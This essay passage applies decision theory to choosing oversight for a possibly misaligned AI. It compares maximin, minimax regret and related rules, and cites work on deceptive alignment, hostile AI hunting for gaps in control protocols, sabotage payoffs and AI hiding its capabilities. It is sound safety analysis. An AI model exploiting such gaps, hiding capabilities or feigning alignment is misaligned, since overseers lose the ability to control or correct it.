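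Maximin follows if the designer also accepts convexity, the axiom that a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either of them. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) outlines Milnor's proof, in which convexity removes the best case. Suppose an option pays 100 in one of a hundred states and 0 in the rest. The hundred versions of this option, each with the 100 in a different state, are equally good. Picking a version at random gives an expected payoff of 1 in every state, and by convexity the random pick is at least as good as any single version, so the original option is worth at most 1. Another of Milnor's axioms lets the designer split states into identical copies without changing the ranking. If the states that pay 0 are split until there are 10,000 states in total, the same argument shows that the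 option is worth at most 0.01. Further splitting brings this limit as close to 0 as the designer likes, so the chance of getting 100 adds nothing to the option's value.

Puppe and Schlag also found a hidden assumption in this argument for maximin. The axioms single out the rule only if the payoffs that are possible in different states overlap. In the three-option table they don't quite overlap, because no option pays more than 0 against an optimal AI or less than 0 with an aligned or careless one. If no other payoffs were possible, a designer could ignore the column for an optimal AI, judge each option by its worst payoff in the other two columns, and still satisfy all of the axioms. This designer would choose close checks. The only axiom that compares payoffs across states lets the designer move them from one state to another, and it doesn't apply if a payoff in one column could never occur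 in another. The payoffs would overlap, and the argument for maximin would hold again, if the designer thought some protocol could pay more than 0 even against an optimal AI.

### Minimax regret

Savage disliked the pessimism of maximin, as Dominitz and Manski recount, and he suggested an alternative in his 1951 review of Wald's book. The regret of an option in a state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the payoff of the option:

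R(x, s) = [ max over z of U(z, s) ] − U(x, s)

The designer then solves:

min over x of [ max over s of R(x, s) ]

The best available payoffs are 100 with an aligned AI, 30 with a careless one and 0 with an optimal one, so the regrets are as follows.

| Option | Aligned AI | Careless AI | Optimal AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI unused | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Use it with close checks | 60 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
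| Use it with light checks | 0 | 10 | 200 | 200 |

Minimax regret selects close checks. Unlike maximin, it counts the 100 that the designer would miss by not using an aligned AI, and it weighs a missed gain of 100 the same as a loss of 100. Dominitz and Manski favor the rule because the largest regret measures how far the designer's choice could fall short of the best one.

The main axiom in its favour is independence. Suppose there is some chance that the designer's decision will never take effect, and that what happens in that case does not depend on the decision. Independence requires the designer to choose as if the decision were certain to take effect.

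Maximin fails this test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company will sell the AI before the designer's decision takes effect. The buyer is a research laboratory that will pay 100 if the AI turns out to be optimal and misaligned, and nothing otherwise. The possible sale halves all the original payoffs, then adds 50 to every option's expected payoff in the right-hand column.

| Option | Aligned AI | Careless AI | Optimal AI |
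|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI unused | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Use it with close checks | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| Use it with light checks | 50 | 10 | −50 |

The worst payoffs are now 0, 15 and −50, so maximin switches to close checks. But the choice between close checks and no use matters only if the sale falls through, and then the original payoffs apply, under which maximin selects no use. Every regret is half what it was, so minimax regret selects close checks with or without the sale. Stoye found that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

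### An unchosen option can change the choice

Minimax regret is peculiar in that adding an option can change the regrets of the existing ones. Suppose the designer also considers using the AI with no checks, for payoffs of 250, 0 and −400. The best payoff available with an aligned AI rises from 100 to 250, which raises the existing options' regrets in that column.

| Option | Aligned AI | Careless AI | Optimal AI | Largest regret |
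|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI unused | 250 | 30 | 0 | 250 |
| Use it with close checks | 210 | 0 | 10 | 210 |
| Use it with light checks | 150 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Use it with no checks | 0 | 30 | 400 | 400 |

The designer now chooses light checks instead of close checks. Nobody has learned anything about the AI, and the new option is the worst of the four by this rule, but adding it changed the choice. The designer would still switch if the possible loss with no checks were four million instead of 400, because the new option affects the choice only by offering the chance of more than 240 with an aligned AI.

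When the options are compared two at a time, close checks win every comparison, yet they lose when all four options are available together. In the pairwise comparisons, close checks have a largest regret of 10 compared with 40 for no use, 60 compared with 190 for light checks, and 210 compared with 390 for no checks.

Expected utility and maximin never behave like this, because the score they give each option doesn't depend on the other options available, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Hurwicz rule has this property too, but it handles the new option badly in another way. Running no checks scores 250 − 650α, so the rule selects it for any α below 0.35.

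Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition. An extra option can't change the ranking of the others unless it is the sole best option in some state, so adding a dominated option never changes that ranking (Gulko and Leung 2015, *Maximin Safety*). People's choices are less consistent. The paper describes an experiment in which 36% of participants chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When other participants could also choose a second, less attractive pen, 46% chose the good one.

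Puppe and Schlag's version of Milnor's basic axioms includes consistent rankings, convexity and equal treatment of the states. Their theorem shows that a designer who accepts these axioms gets maximin by adding full independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak form of the other independence axiom. Adding the other axiom in full, along with the weaker condition on extra options, gives minimax regret. Expected utility satisfies both independence axioms in full, but it treats some states as more likely than others.

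Some theorists do not regard the effect as a flaw. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity in a person's choices. On that view, someone without probabilities would naturally pay attention to what else they could have done. In practice, the designer still has the difficulty of deciding which options to list. A company may have ruled out running an AI with no checks long ago, but whether it lists that option still affects how closely it checks the AI, which gives some power to whoever writes the list.

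### Maxmin expected utility

Maximin and minimax regret have no place for partial knowledge. A designer may be unable to say that an AI is optimal and misaligned with probability 7%, but quite sure that the figure is below 50%. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule, from 1989, uses such knowledge. For a set of priors C, the designer solves:

max over x of { min over p in C of [ the sum over s of p(s) × U(x, s) ] }

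The rule becomes expected utility when C contains a single distribution, and maximin when C contains every possible distribution, since one of those distributions makes the worst state certain.

Suppose again that a careless AI has probability 8%, but that the probability p of an optimal one is known only to lie in some interval. The expected payoffs of close and light checks, 39.2 − 50p and 93.6 − 300p, both fall as p rises, so each is lowest at the upper end of the interval. Light checks have the higher minimum if the upper end is below about 21.8%, and close checks are best from there to about 78%, above which the designer leaves the AI unused. Raising the upper end from 10% to 30% lowers the minimum for light checks from 63.6 to 3.6, but the minimum for close checks only from 34.2 to 24.2.

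The lower end of the range makes no difference. A designer who thinks the probability is between 0 and 30% behaves exactly like one who is certain that it is 30%, because the same distribution is worst for both ways of using the AI. In Ellsberg's urn the worst distribution depends on the bet, since a bet on black does worst with no black balls and a bet on red or yellow does worst with 60 black balls. The worst distribution would also depend on the designer's choice if one option did better the more likely the AI was to be hostile, as a contract with the research laboratory might.

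Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem adds two axioms to the usual ones. The first is uncertainty aversion, which is the same condition as convexity. Somebody who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow should not mind letting a coin decide. If the set of priors includes every mixture of black and yellow, the rule values each bet as if it had no chance of winning, but the coin gives a 1/3 chance whatever is in the urn. The second is certainty independence, a weak form of the independence axiom that applies only when the outcome unrelated to the decision is the same in every state, and so cannot offset a bad payoff in one of them. It does not cover the sale to the laboratory, which paid only if the AI was optimal. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that the set of priors contains a single distribution exactly when a coin toss between equally good options never makes the person better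 off.

Ellsberg had already suggested a special case in 1961. The designer makes a best estimate of the probabilities, weights it by their confidence in it, ρ, and gives the remaining weight to the worst distribution that still seems reasonable. Suppose the best estimate is 8% for a careless AI and 10% for an optimal one, and the designer can't rule out any distribution. Close checks score 34.2ρ − 10(1 − ρ), and light checks score 63.6ρ − 200(1 − ρ). The designer chooses light checks if ρ is above about 0.87, close checks if it is between about 0.23 and 0.87, and leaves the AI unused if it is lower. This rule may be easier to apply than an interval for a designer who has an estimate but doesn't fully trust it.

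One can also put a Hurwicz weight α on the set of priors and score each option as α times its lowest expected payoff plus 1 − α times its highest. But nobody can tell from the designer's choices in the example whether the designer is cautious or simply uncertain, because a weight of 2/3 with an interval from 0 to 30% gives the same choices as a weight of 1 with an upper end of 20%. Machina and Siniscalchi make this point with the urn and warn against reading α as a measure of ambiguity aversion.

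In Truman Bewley's model, some options can't be ranked. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. If the probability of an optimal AI is between 10% and 30%, both light and close checks are better than leaving the AI unused. But light checks have the higher expected payoff at 10% and close checks at 30%, so neither is better than the other. Bewley suggests that people in this position keep whatever they already have, so a company would go on using whichever kind of check it has always used.

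Regret can also be used with a set of priors, and then the lower end of the interval matters. With the probability of a careless AI still at 8%, the expected regret is 55.2 − 50p for close checks and 0.8 + 200p for light checks. If p lies between 0 and 25%, the largest expected regret is 55.2 for close checks and 50.8 for light checks, so the designer chooses light checks. If evidence then rules out everything below 20%, the largest expected regret for close checks drops to 45.2, while that for light checks stays at 50.8, so the designer switches to close checks. Under maxmin expected utility, the designer chooses close checks both times. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) refines the regret approach by weighting each distribution by its significance, so that one far-fetched distribution need not determine the choice.

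The five main rules give the following choices in the original three-option table, with the probability of a careless AI set at 8% for the rules that require it.

| Rule | What the designer must supply besides payoffs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A probability p that the AI is optimal | Light checks if p is below 21.8%, close checks up to 78%, otherwise no use |
| Maximin | Nothing | No use |
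| Hurwicz | A weight α on the worst case | Light checks if α is below 0.24, close checks up to 0.8, otherwise no use |
| Minimax regret | A full list of the available options | Close checks |
| Maxmin expected utility | The highest possible p | Light checks if it is below 21.8%, close checks up to 78%, otherwise no use |

The choice of rule can matter less than the number the designer puts into it. Two designers who both use maxmin expected utility will disagree if one sets an upper limit of 20% and the other 25%. But a designer who uses minimax regret and one who uses the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 will both choose close checks.

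### Smoother kinds of caution

Under maxmin expected utility, a distribution is either in the set or out of it, and the worst one in the set decides everything. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more gradual rule in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. The designer gives each distribution k a probability M(k) of being the right one, works out the option's expected payoff E(x, k) under each, and solves:

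max over x of the sum over k of M(k) × φ(E(x, k))

If φ is a straight line, the rule is expected utility with the average of the distributions. If φ gets flatter as expected payoffs rise, low expected payoffs weigh more than high ones, so the designer is averse to ambiguity.

Suppose the probability of an optimal AI is equally likely to be 3% or 31%, with a careless AI at 8% as before. Light checks have an expected payoff of 84.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, while close checks have 37.7 and 23.7. Let φ be the square root, as in Machina and Siniscalchi's example. Light checks then score (9.20 + 0.77)/2, or about 4.99, and close checks score (6.14 + 4.87)/2, or about 5.50, so the designer chooses close checks. An expected utility maximiser would average the two probabilities to 17% and choose light checks.

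Under expected utility, the designer moves to close checks only if the 31% figure has a probability of at least 67%. Under the smooth rule, the threshold is about 43%. Under maxmin expected utility, the designer moves to close checks whenever the figure is in the set, however unlikely it is.

To use this rule, the designer needs M, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Someone who can't say how likely an AI is to be hostile may find it no easier to assign a probability to each possible answer. Machina and Siniscalchi add that observing a person's choices usually isn't enough to determine M and φ separately. One can settle a bet on an urn's contents by opening the urn, but there is no equally simple way to settle a bet on an AI's goals.

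Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from one reference distribution p* and allow for the possibility that it is wrong. The designer scores each option by:

min over q of [ the sum over s of q(s) × U(x, s) + θ × D(q, p*) ]

Here q can be any distribution, and D(q, p*) is the relative entropy, the sum over s of q(s) × log(q(s)/p*(s)). It is 0 if q equals p* and grows as q moves away from p*, so a distribution far from p* counts against an option only if the option's expected utility under it is very low. θ sets the size of the penalty. A very large θ keeps q close to p*, which amounts to maximizing expected utility under p*, while a θ near 0 gives maximin.

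Machina and Siniscalchi describe the minimisation as the work of a "malevolent Nature" that incurs a penalty for changing the probabilities. This Nature is an imaginary opponent, distinct from the AI, and it appears in the calculation even if the designer thinks the AI is almost certainly aligned. Maxmin expected utility is the case where the penalty is zero for distributions in the set and infinite for all others.

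The minimum is −θ × log of the sum over s of p*(s) × exp(−U(x, s)/θ). If the reference distribution is 87% aligned, 8% careless and 5% optimal, light checks have an expected utility of 78.6 and close checks 36.7. With θ = 100, however, close checks score about 36 and light checks about 28. The minimising distribution puts a probability of about 49% on an optimal AI for light checks, but only about 8% for close checks. Light checks do so badly against an optimal AI that raising its probability this far lowers expected utility by more than it adds in penalty. The designer chooses light checks if θ is above about 111, chooses close checks if θ is between about 3.3 and 111, and doesn't use the AI at all if θ is lower.

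The online book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes doubt about the probabilities given to the different models from doubt about the models themselves. In the example, the penalty covers doubt about the 5%, but not doubt about whether close checks would limit the loss to 10. To cover the second doubt, the designer would have to add columns with larger losses to the table and give each a reference probability.

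The formula also shows that, in a table like this one, the penalty approach ranks options exactly as expected utility would for someone who fully trusts p* but values a payoff U at −exp(−U/θ). So a designer who fears that the 5% is too low can make all the same choices as one who accepts it but especially dislikes large losses. However, better evidence for the 5% should reassure only the first designer.

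Doubling every payoff in the table doesn't change the choice under the five main rules, because it doubles every score and every regret. But under the penalty approach, it has the same effect on the choice as halving θ. A designer with θ = 150 who uses light checks would switch to close checks if every payoff doubled and the reference probabilities stayed the same.

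## When assuming the worst is justified and when it is overcautious

In the three-option example, a designer who follows maximin leaves the AI unused, no matter how valuable an aligned one would be. Whether that is prudent or overcautious depends partly on why the designer is thinking about the worst case. People who work on AI safety do so for several different reasons.

### Why people plan for the worst

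Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) because he thinks people often confuse them.

One reason to assume the worst is that a hostile AI actively looks for ways to do harm. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking such an AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, and expects the AI to find a trap that they miss. The AI can be dangerous even if only a tiny share of its possible actions would be disastrous, because it doesn't pick its actions at random. Suppose a protocol has 100 gaps and a random error has a 0.01% chance of hitting each one. Closing 99 of the gaps cuts the chance of harm from about 1% to 0.01%. But if a hostile AI can find whichever gap is left, closing the other 99 barely reduces the risk.

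Another reason to assume the worst is that most possible outcomes may be bad even though nobody is aiming for them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training has more ways to produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals than one that really does. If they are right, developers will probably get a hostile AI. Shlegeris points out that if half the AIs that training might produce were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. Making hostile AIs rarer therefore reduces the risk proportionally.

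People also assume the worst because they want a solution that works in general. Cryptographers design their systems as if an eavesdropper read every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a method that is safe under that assumption is also safe when eavesdroppers read less. The assumption is also simple to work with, since nobody has to estimate how often eavesdroppers listen or what they look for. It can make the problem impossible to solve, but a cryptographer who discovers this at least learns that the messages need some other kind of protection.

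Finally, people may work on bad cases because that is where their work makes the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success p depends on how much progress a has been made and how hard the problem h turns out to be:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − h))

A little extra progress then raises the chance of success, p, at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if success and failure are equally likely but only about 0.01 if the chance of failure is 1% or 99%. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, with a 1% chance of failure, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 50% chance of failure. Work that helps only if the problem is hard raises the overall chance of success at a rate of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per unit of progress, compared with about 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for work that helps only if it is easy. The hard case therefore deserves more effort even though it is nine times less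 likely. By the same argument, a pessimist who thinks failure is almost certain should work on cases that are better than expected.

Shlegeris also mentions long lists of failures that are each unlikely. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1% probability, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen, so preventing them can be worthwhile even though each sounds far-fetched.

Mary Phuong, another AI safety researcher, suggested to him separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. The claims that the AI is working against the designer and that most possible outcomes are bad are both predictions. Looking for a general solution and focusing on where effort matters most are ways of working, and somebody can adopt either while thinking that the worst case is unlikely.

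A designer's reason for assuming the worst affects how they can answer a critic who calls a scenario far-fetched. A designer who uses the assumption to find a general solution can agree and keep using it. One who thinks most outcomes are bad has to argue about how common the bad ones are. But if the designer thinks the AI is searching for harmful actions, the critic must show either that the AI isn't searching or that the search would find nothing.

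Only this last belief supports modelling the AI as an optimal opponent. A designer who assumes an optimal opponent for generality can still learn a lot from the control evaluation, but it won't show how likely the AI is to do harm.

### The argument for the worst case, premise by premise

The usual argument for judging protocols by their worst outcome has four premises:

1. The AI may be hostile.
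2. A hostile AI can find the weakest point in the protocol.
3. The loss would be grave and irreversible.
4. Nobody can defend a probability for any of this.

It concludes that the designer should choose the protocol whose worst outcome is least bad.

Hardly anyone would deny that a capable AI may be hostile, because this is such a weak claim. Leaving the AI unused may also end in disaster, perhaps because the AI would have stopped an epidemic. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough to justify precautions, a designer would have to guard against every option at once. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), which is about climate change, the philosopher Henry Shue suggests a way to exclude fantasies without using probabilities. Under his "anti-paranoia requirement", there must be a well-understood mechanism that would cause the harm, and observations that the conditions for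 it are coming together.

There is partial evidence for assuming that an AI could be hostile. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mechanism that could make it so, although nobody understands this mechanism as well as the greenhouse effect. Observations are mixed, since most of the incidents that Google DeepMind flagged among its coding agents happened because the agents misunderstood instructions or pursued their tasks overzealously. This evidence seems enough to take hostility seriously in an agent that can plan and act on its own, but not in a spam filter.

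Whether a hostile AI can find the weakest point depends on how capable it is. If it finds each of n gaps independently with probability f, it finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 0.5, closing nine gaps out of ten lowers this probability from 99.9% to 50%. With f = 0.05, it falls from 40% to 5%, so closing gaps is almost as useful against a weak opponent as against accidents. An optimal opponent has f = 1. The designer may not know f, because a hostile AI has a reason to hide what it can do.

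A more serious objection is that a misaligned AI may not want the outcome that is worst for the designer, since exploiting the most damaging weakness may not help it. But again, the designer doesn't know what the AI wants. If every possible action would be best for some goal the AI might have, preparing for all of these goals is the same as preparing for the worst case.

But a designer usually knows something about an AI's goals, and even a little knowledge can be enough to avoid the worst-case protocol. In the earlier two-task example, if sabotage of task B, the software that allocates computing time, goes unreviewed, the designer loses 4 and the AI gains 8. Suppose the designer knows only that the AI would gain at most g from sabotaging task A, the payment system. An AI that knows the review probabilities will certainly prefer B if the reviewer checks A with a probability just above g/(g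 + 8), and the designer then loses about 4g/(g + 8). If g is 8, the loss is about 2, compared with 2.86 under maximin. The two protocols become the same only when g reaches 20, so the worst-case protocol is overcautious here unless the AI might gain at least two and a half times as much from breaking the payment system as from getting more computing time.

Maximin ignores gains entirely, so even a grave and irreversible loss justifies it only if the designer thinks no gain could make up for that loss. Severity alone isn't enough, because the payoffs already reflect it, and a designer who maximises expected utility will also avoid large losses that are likely enough. The deaths of many people may be a loss that no gain could make up for, but a bug that someone can fix the next morning is not.

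Irreversibility matters for a different reason, which the philosopher Lara Buchak brings out in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). You may well prefer $4 to a coin toss that pays $10 on heads. But if you can make the same choice a hundred times, the tosses will almost certainly pay more. They pay less only if fewer than 40 come up heads, and the chance of that is less than 2%. A designer who makes many small decisions about AI can similarly let the losses and gains average out, as long as no single loss ends the series.

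This reassurance applies to independent gambles such as coin tosses, but an AI's tasks may not be independent. If one AI does a thousand tasks, it is either hostile on all of them or on none, so the designer should treat them as closer to a single large gamble.

**Nobody can defend a probability.** Followers of Savage reject this premise. They think everyone's choices reveal probabilities, so the distinction between risk and ambiguity has no practical meaning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and that one could work out subjective probabilities from those. It doesn't follow that the dogs never face uncertainty, or that anyone should rely on those numbers.

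Sunstein accepts a milder objection, that complete ignorance is rare. People can often say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%, even if they can't say where in that range, which he calls bounded uncertainty. A designer in that position can use maxmin expected utility instead of maximin, so the fourth premise supports maximin only for a designer who can't rule out any probability.

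A designer may also be able to argue for caution without claiming that the probabilities are unknowable. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak says caution can come either from not knowing the probabilities or from giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. She regards the second as the better foundation. A designer who reasons this way doesn't have to abandon caution when somebody produces an estimate.

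### Harsanyi's plane and Sunstein's regulators

John Harsanyi recommended maximin for certain games in 1966, but he rejected it as a general rule for choosing under uncertainty. His *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) replies to John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* to argue that a just society should be arranged to benefit its worst-off members.

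Harsanyi asks you to imagine that you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, you would have to fly there at once, and the plane might crash.

| Choice | The plane would crash | The plane would not crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | A poor job, and you live | A poor job, and you live |
| Chicago job | You die | An excellent job, and you live |

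The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin requires you to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much you would prefer Chicago. Suppose that, compared with the New York job, the Chicago job is worth 1 to you and dying is worth −100,000. Expected utility then favours Chicago if the chance of a crash is below about one in 100,000, whereas maximin favours New York even if the chance is one in a trillion. Harsanyi adds that someone who really followed maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

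He concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but says this happens only when expected utility would lead to much the same choices. When the two rules lead to very different choices, he thinks maximin's choice is always unreasonable.

Harsanyi's example is persuasive partly because everyone knows that crashes are rare. Defenders of maximin usually recommend it only when the probabilities are unknown, so they could accept his whole argument about the plane. Sunstein gives a similar answer to economists who object that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. He argues that following the rule when the probabilities are unknown doesn't express any attitude to known risks. But he admits that the objection regains some force under bounded uncertainty. Someone who knows that a disaster has a probability between 0.02% and 0.05% and still thinks only about the disaster is behaving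 much like Harsanyi's nervous traveller.

Sunstein's own case against maximin is more about the benefits it gives up. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, although he finds it attractive under certain conditions. His later paper describes a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, where the probabilities are unknown. Maximin would require banning it to avoid the possible loss. He expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would similarly mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

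Assuming the worst can even make people less safe. Sunstein imagines a society that faces dozens of possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and other extremely bad but not catastrophic dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on eliminating one possible catastrophe, it will have nothing left for the dangers that are very likely. A company whose reviewers all look for deliberate sabotage could likewise miss the ordinary mistakes its AI makes every day.

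He proposes a rough comparison that requires no probabilities. The designer asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 15 or −6 and another could yield 10 or −5. Choosing the second for its better worst case makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is trivial and the extra 5 in the first option's best case is important.

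Sunstein also cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a principle for distributing goods. Most people wanted to maximise the average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. Similarly, a designer could exclude any protocol whose worst outcome is below some floor and choose among the rest by their likely benefits. In the three-option example, a floor of −50 would exclude light checks but not close ones. However, someone has to choose the floor, and a small change in it can exclude an option.

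### The worst case of not using the AI

Harsanyi's example also relies on an unrealistic assumption, which he mentions only in passing, that your chance of dying soon from any other cause is zero. Without it, the worst outcome of both jobs is death, so maximin no longer recommends the New York job. It ranks the two jobs equally, even if the Chicago job is far better and the flight is almost perfectly safe.

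Someone who says not using an AI is safest may be making the same mistake. In the three-option example, leaving the AI unused was worth 0 in every state only because the other payoffs were measured relative to it. In reality, a hospital that doesn't use an AI may miss diagnoses, and a company that doesn't use one may overlook flaws in its software.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argues against what he calls the strong precautionary principle, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. He says the principle is paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates such a risk. Taken literally, it would forbid a designer both to use an untrusted AI and to refrain from using it.

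The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the reply that this is a caricature, because most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and the harms from acting and not acting are seldom equally balanced. That seems a fair defence of precaution in general, but it doesn't show that not using an AI is always the cautious option, because which harm is greater varies from one use to another.

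Including the losses from non-use in the table weakens the case for maximin less than one might expect, though. The encyclopedia describes an example by Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody is sure why. Adding iron acetate might save it, or the lake might recover without help, or it might die whatever anyone does. The example assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water.

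| Option | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Doing nothing could mean losing the lake, but maximin still recommends it because the treatment could fail and also do harm. Minimax regret recommends the treatment because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks maximin identifies the truly precautionary choice here. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule for precaution because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

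An untrusted AI can create the same problem. Suppose a company's software may contain a flaw that would cost it 50, and that an aligned AI would find the flaw. Leaving the AI unused now has a worst outcome of −50. But a hostile AI would leave the flaw in place and do further damage. If close checks limited that damage to 10, using the AI would have a worst outcome of −60, so a maximin designer would still leave it unused. The missed benefit would change that choice only if the AI helped reliably even when hostile, or if the worst outcome without the AI were worse than any possible outcome with it.

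A designer who ignores what others will do may also underestimate the downside of not using an AI. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that a country with a strict climate policy may drive its polluting industries to countries with weaker ones. Similarly, a cautious AI company might lose customers to a competitor that checks less. How much this matters depends on whether the competitor's AI is a good substitute. A company that doesn't want to be careful could also use this argument as an excuse.

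### Gardiner's conditions for precaution

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used some remarks by Rawls to argue that maximin is reasonable in a limited class of cases. In his example, one option will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and the other will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you would be foolish to risk a bullet for an extra $50. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for what Gardiner called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle:

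- There is no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

The nervous traveller's case fails at least two of the conditions, since crash rates are well known and the Chicago job matters a great deal. Gardiner thinks the principle fits the everyday case of buying insurance.

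For an untrusted AI, the second condition is usually the hardest to meet, because a company deciding whether to use an AI at all probably cares very much about what it would gain. The condition is easier to meet for the designer's smaller decisions, such as which permissions to give the AI. An AI that writes software might save an employee a few minutes a week if it could also delete the company's backups. Nobody knows how likely the AI is to misuse this permission, the loss could be ruinous, and the few minutes hardly matter. Gardiner's conditions therefore support refusing the permission, but not refusing to use the AI.

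Sunstein worries that the principle is trivial, because everyone would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. But people do not always take cheap precautions. The encyclopedia gives the example of asbestos, where regulators waited for scientific proof of harm until it was too late to prevent much of the damage. A rule against waiting for a probability can therefore be useful to a designer, even if it sounds obvious afterwards.

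Another objection is that the conditions can be applied only once the options are clearly defined, and defining them is the hardest work. Steigleder and colleagues observe that in Rawls's thought experiment, one decision-maker chooses between two clearly defined options. Climate policy has many decision-makers, and nobody knows in detail what a fully decarbonised energy system would look like or what risks it would bring. "Use the AI with close checks" is also vague until someone has specified who will check what, and the designer can't know whether the gains they are giving up are small until they know what resources the checks would require. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further. It denies that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions even about the standard environmental cases, and suggests that a variety of precautionary practices from navigation captures them better.

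A designer who finds maximin too extreme can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with an option's worst payoff and adds the gain from each payoff to the next better one. It multiplies each gain by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better payoff and r describes the designer's attitude to risk. Expected utility multiplies each gain by p itself. A cautious designer might use r(p) = p².

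Her example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer has a utility of 1, success as a musician has 10, and failure in either career has 0. The chance of success is 99% in law and 10% in music, so the expected utilities are 0.99 and 1. With r(p) = p², law scores 0.98 and music 0.1. Law would still score higher if success as a musician had a utility of 90, but not if it had a utility of 100. Maximin ranks the two careers equally, because the worst outcome of both is failure.

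In the three-option example without the careless AI, a designer who maximises expected utility switches from light to close checks when the probability of hostility reaches 24%, and stops using the AI at 80%. A more cautious designer, with r(p) = p², makes these changes at about 13% and 55%, though a large enough gain can still outweigh the danger.

Buchak adds that when a decision affects other people and you don't know how they feel about risk, you should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She uses this ethical principle to argue for strict climate policies on behalf of future generations. The principle would also give a designer a reason to be more careful with an AI that could harm the public than with one that could harm only the company.

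### The price of robustness

Another way to avoid overcaution is to limit how many things the designer assumes will go wrong at once. In robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, planners apply maximin to uncertain numbers such as costs or weights. If every number can take its worst value at the same time, the result is often very conservative. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). For uncertain costs, it has the following form:

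actual cost of item i = cᵢ + dᵢzᵢ, where each zᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of all the zᵢ is at most Γ

Here cᵢ is the normal cost of an item and dᵢ is the most it could rise. The planner prepares for the worst choice of z that the limit Γ allows. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes Γ as an adversary's budget for attacks. If Γ is 0, no costs rise, and if it equals the number of items, all of them can. The adversary still does as much harm as its budget allows, so the planner limits what it can do without assuming anything about what it wants.

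Bertsimas and Sim tested the idea on a problem with 200 items, each of which could weigh up to 10% more or less than expected. The planner had to choose the most valuable selection within a weight limit. Protecting against errors in all 200 weights lowered the selection's value by 5.5%. Protecting against errors in about 37 of them lowered it by only 1.5%, and the chance of exceeding the limit was no more than about 0.6%. According to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026), the method has become one of the most popular of its kind, with applications in inventory planning, power supply and vehicle routing.

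Suppose a designer could give an AI up to ten tasks, where failure on the least important task would cause a loss of 1, failure on the next a loss of 2, and so on up to 10. The designer has a reserve that can cover a total loss of 27. If every task might fail, the designer can safely assign at most six, because even the seven smallest losses add up to 28. But if no more than three tasks can fail at once, the designer can safely assign all ten, four more than before, because the three largest losses add up to exactly 27.

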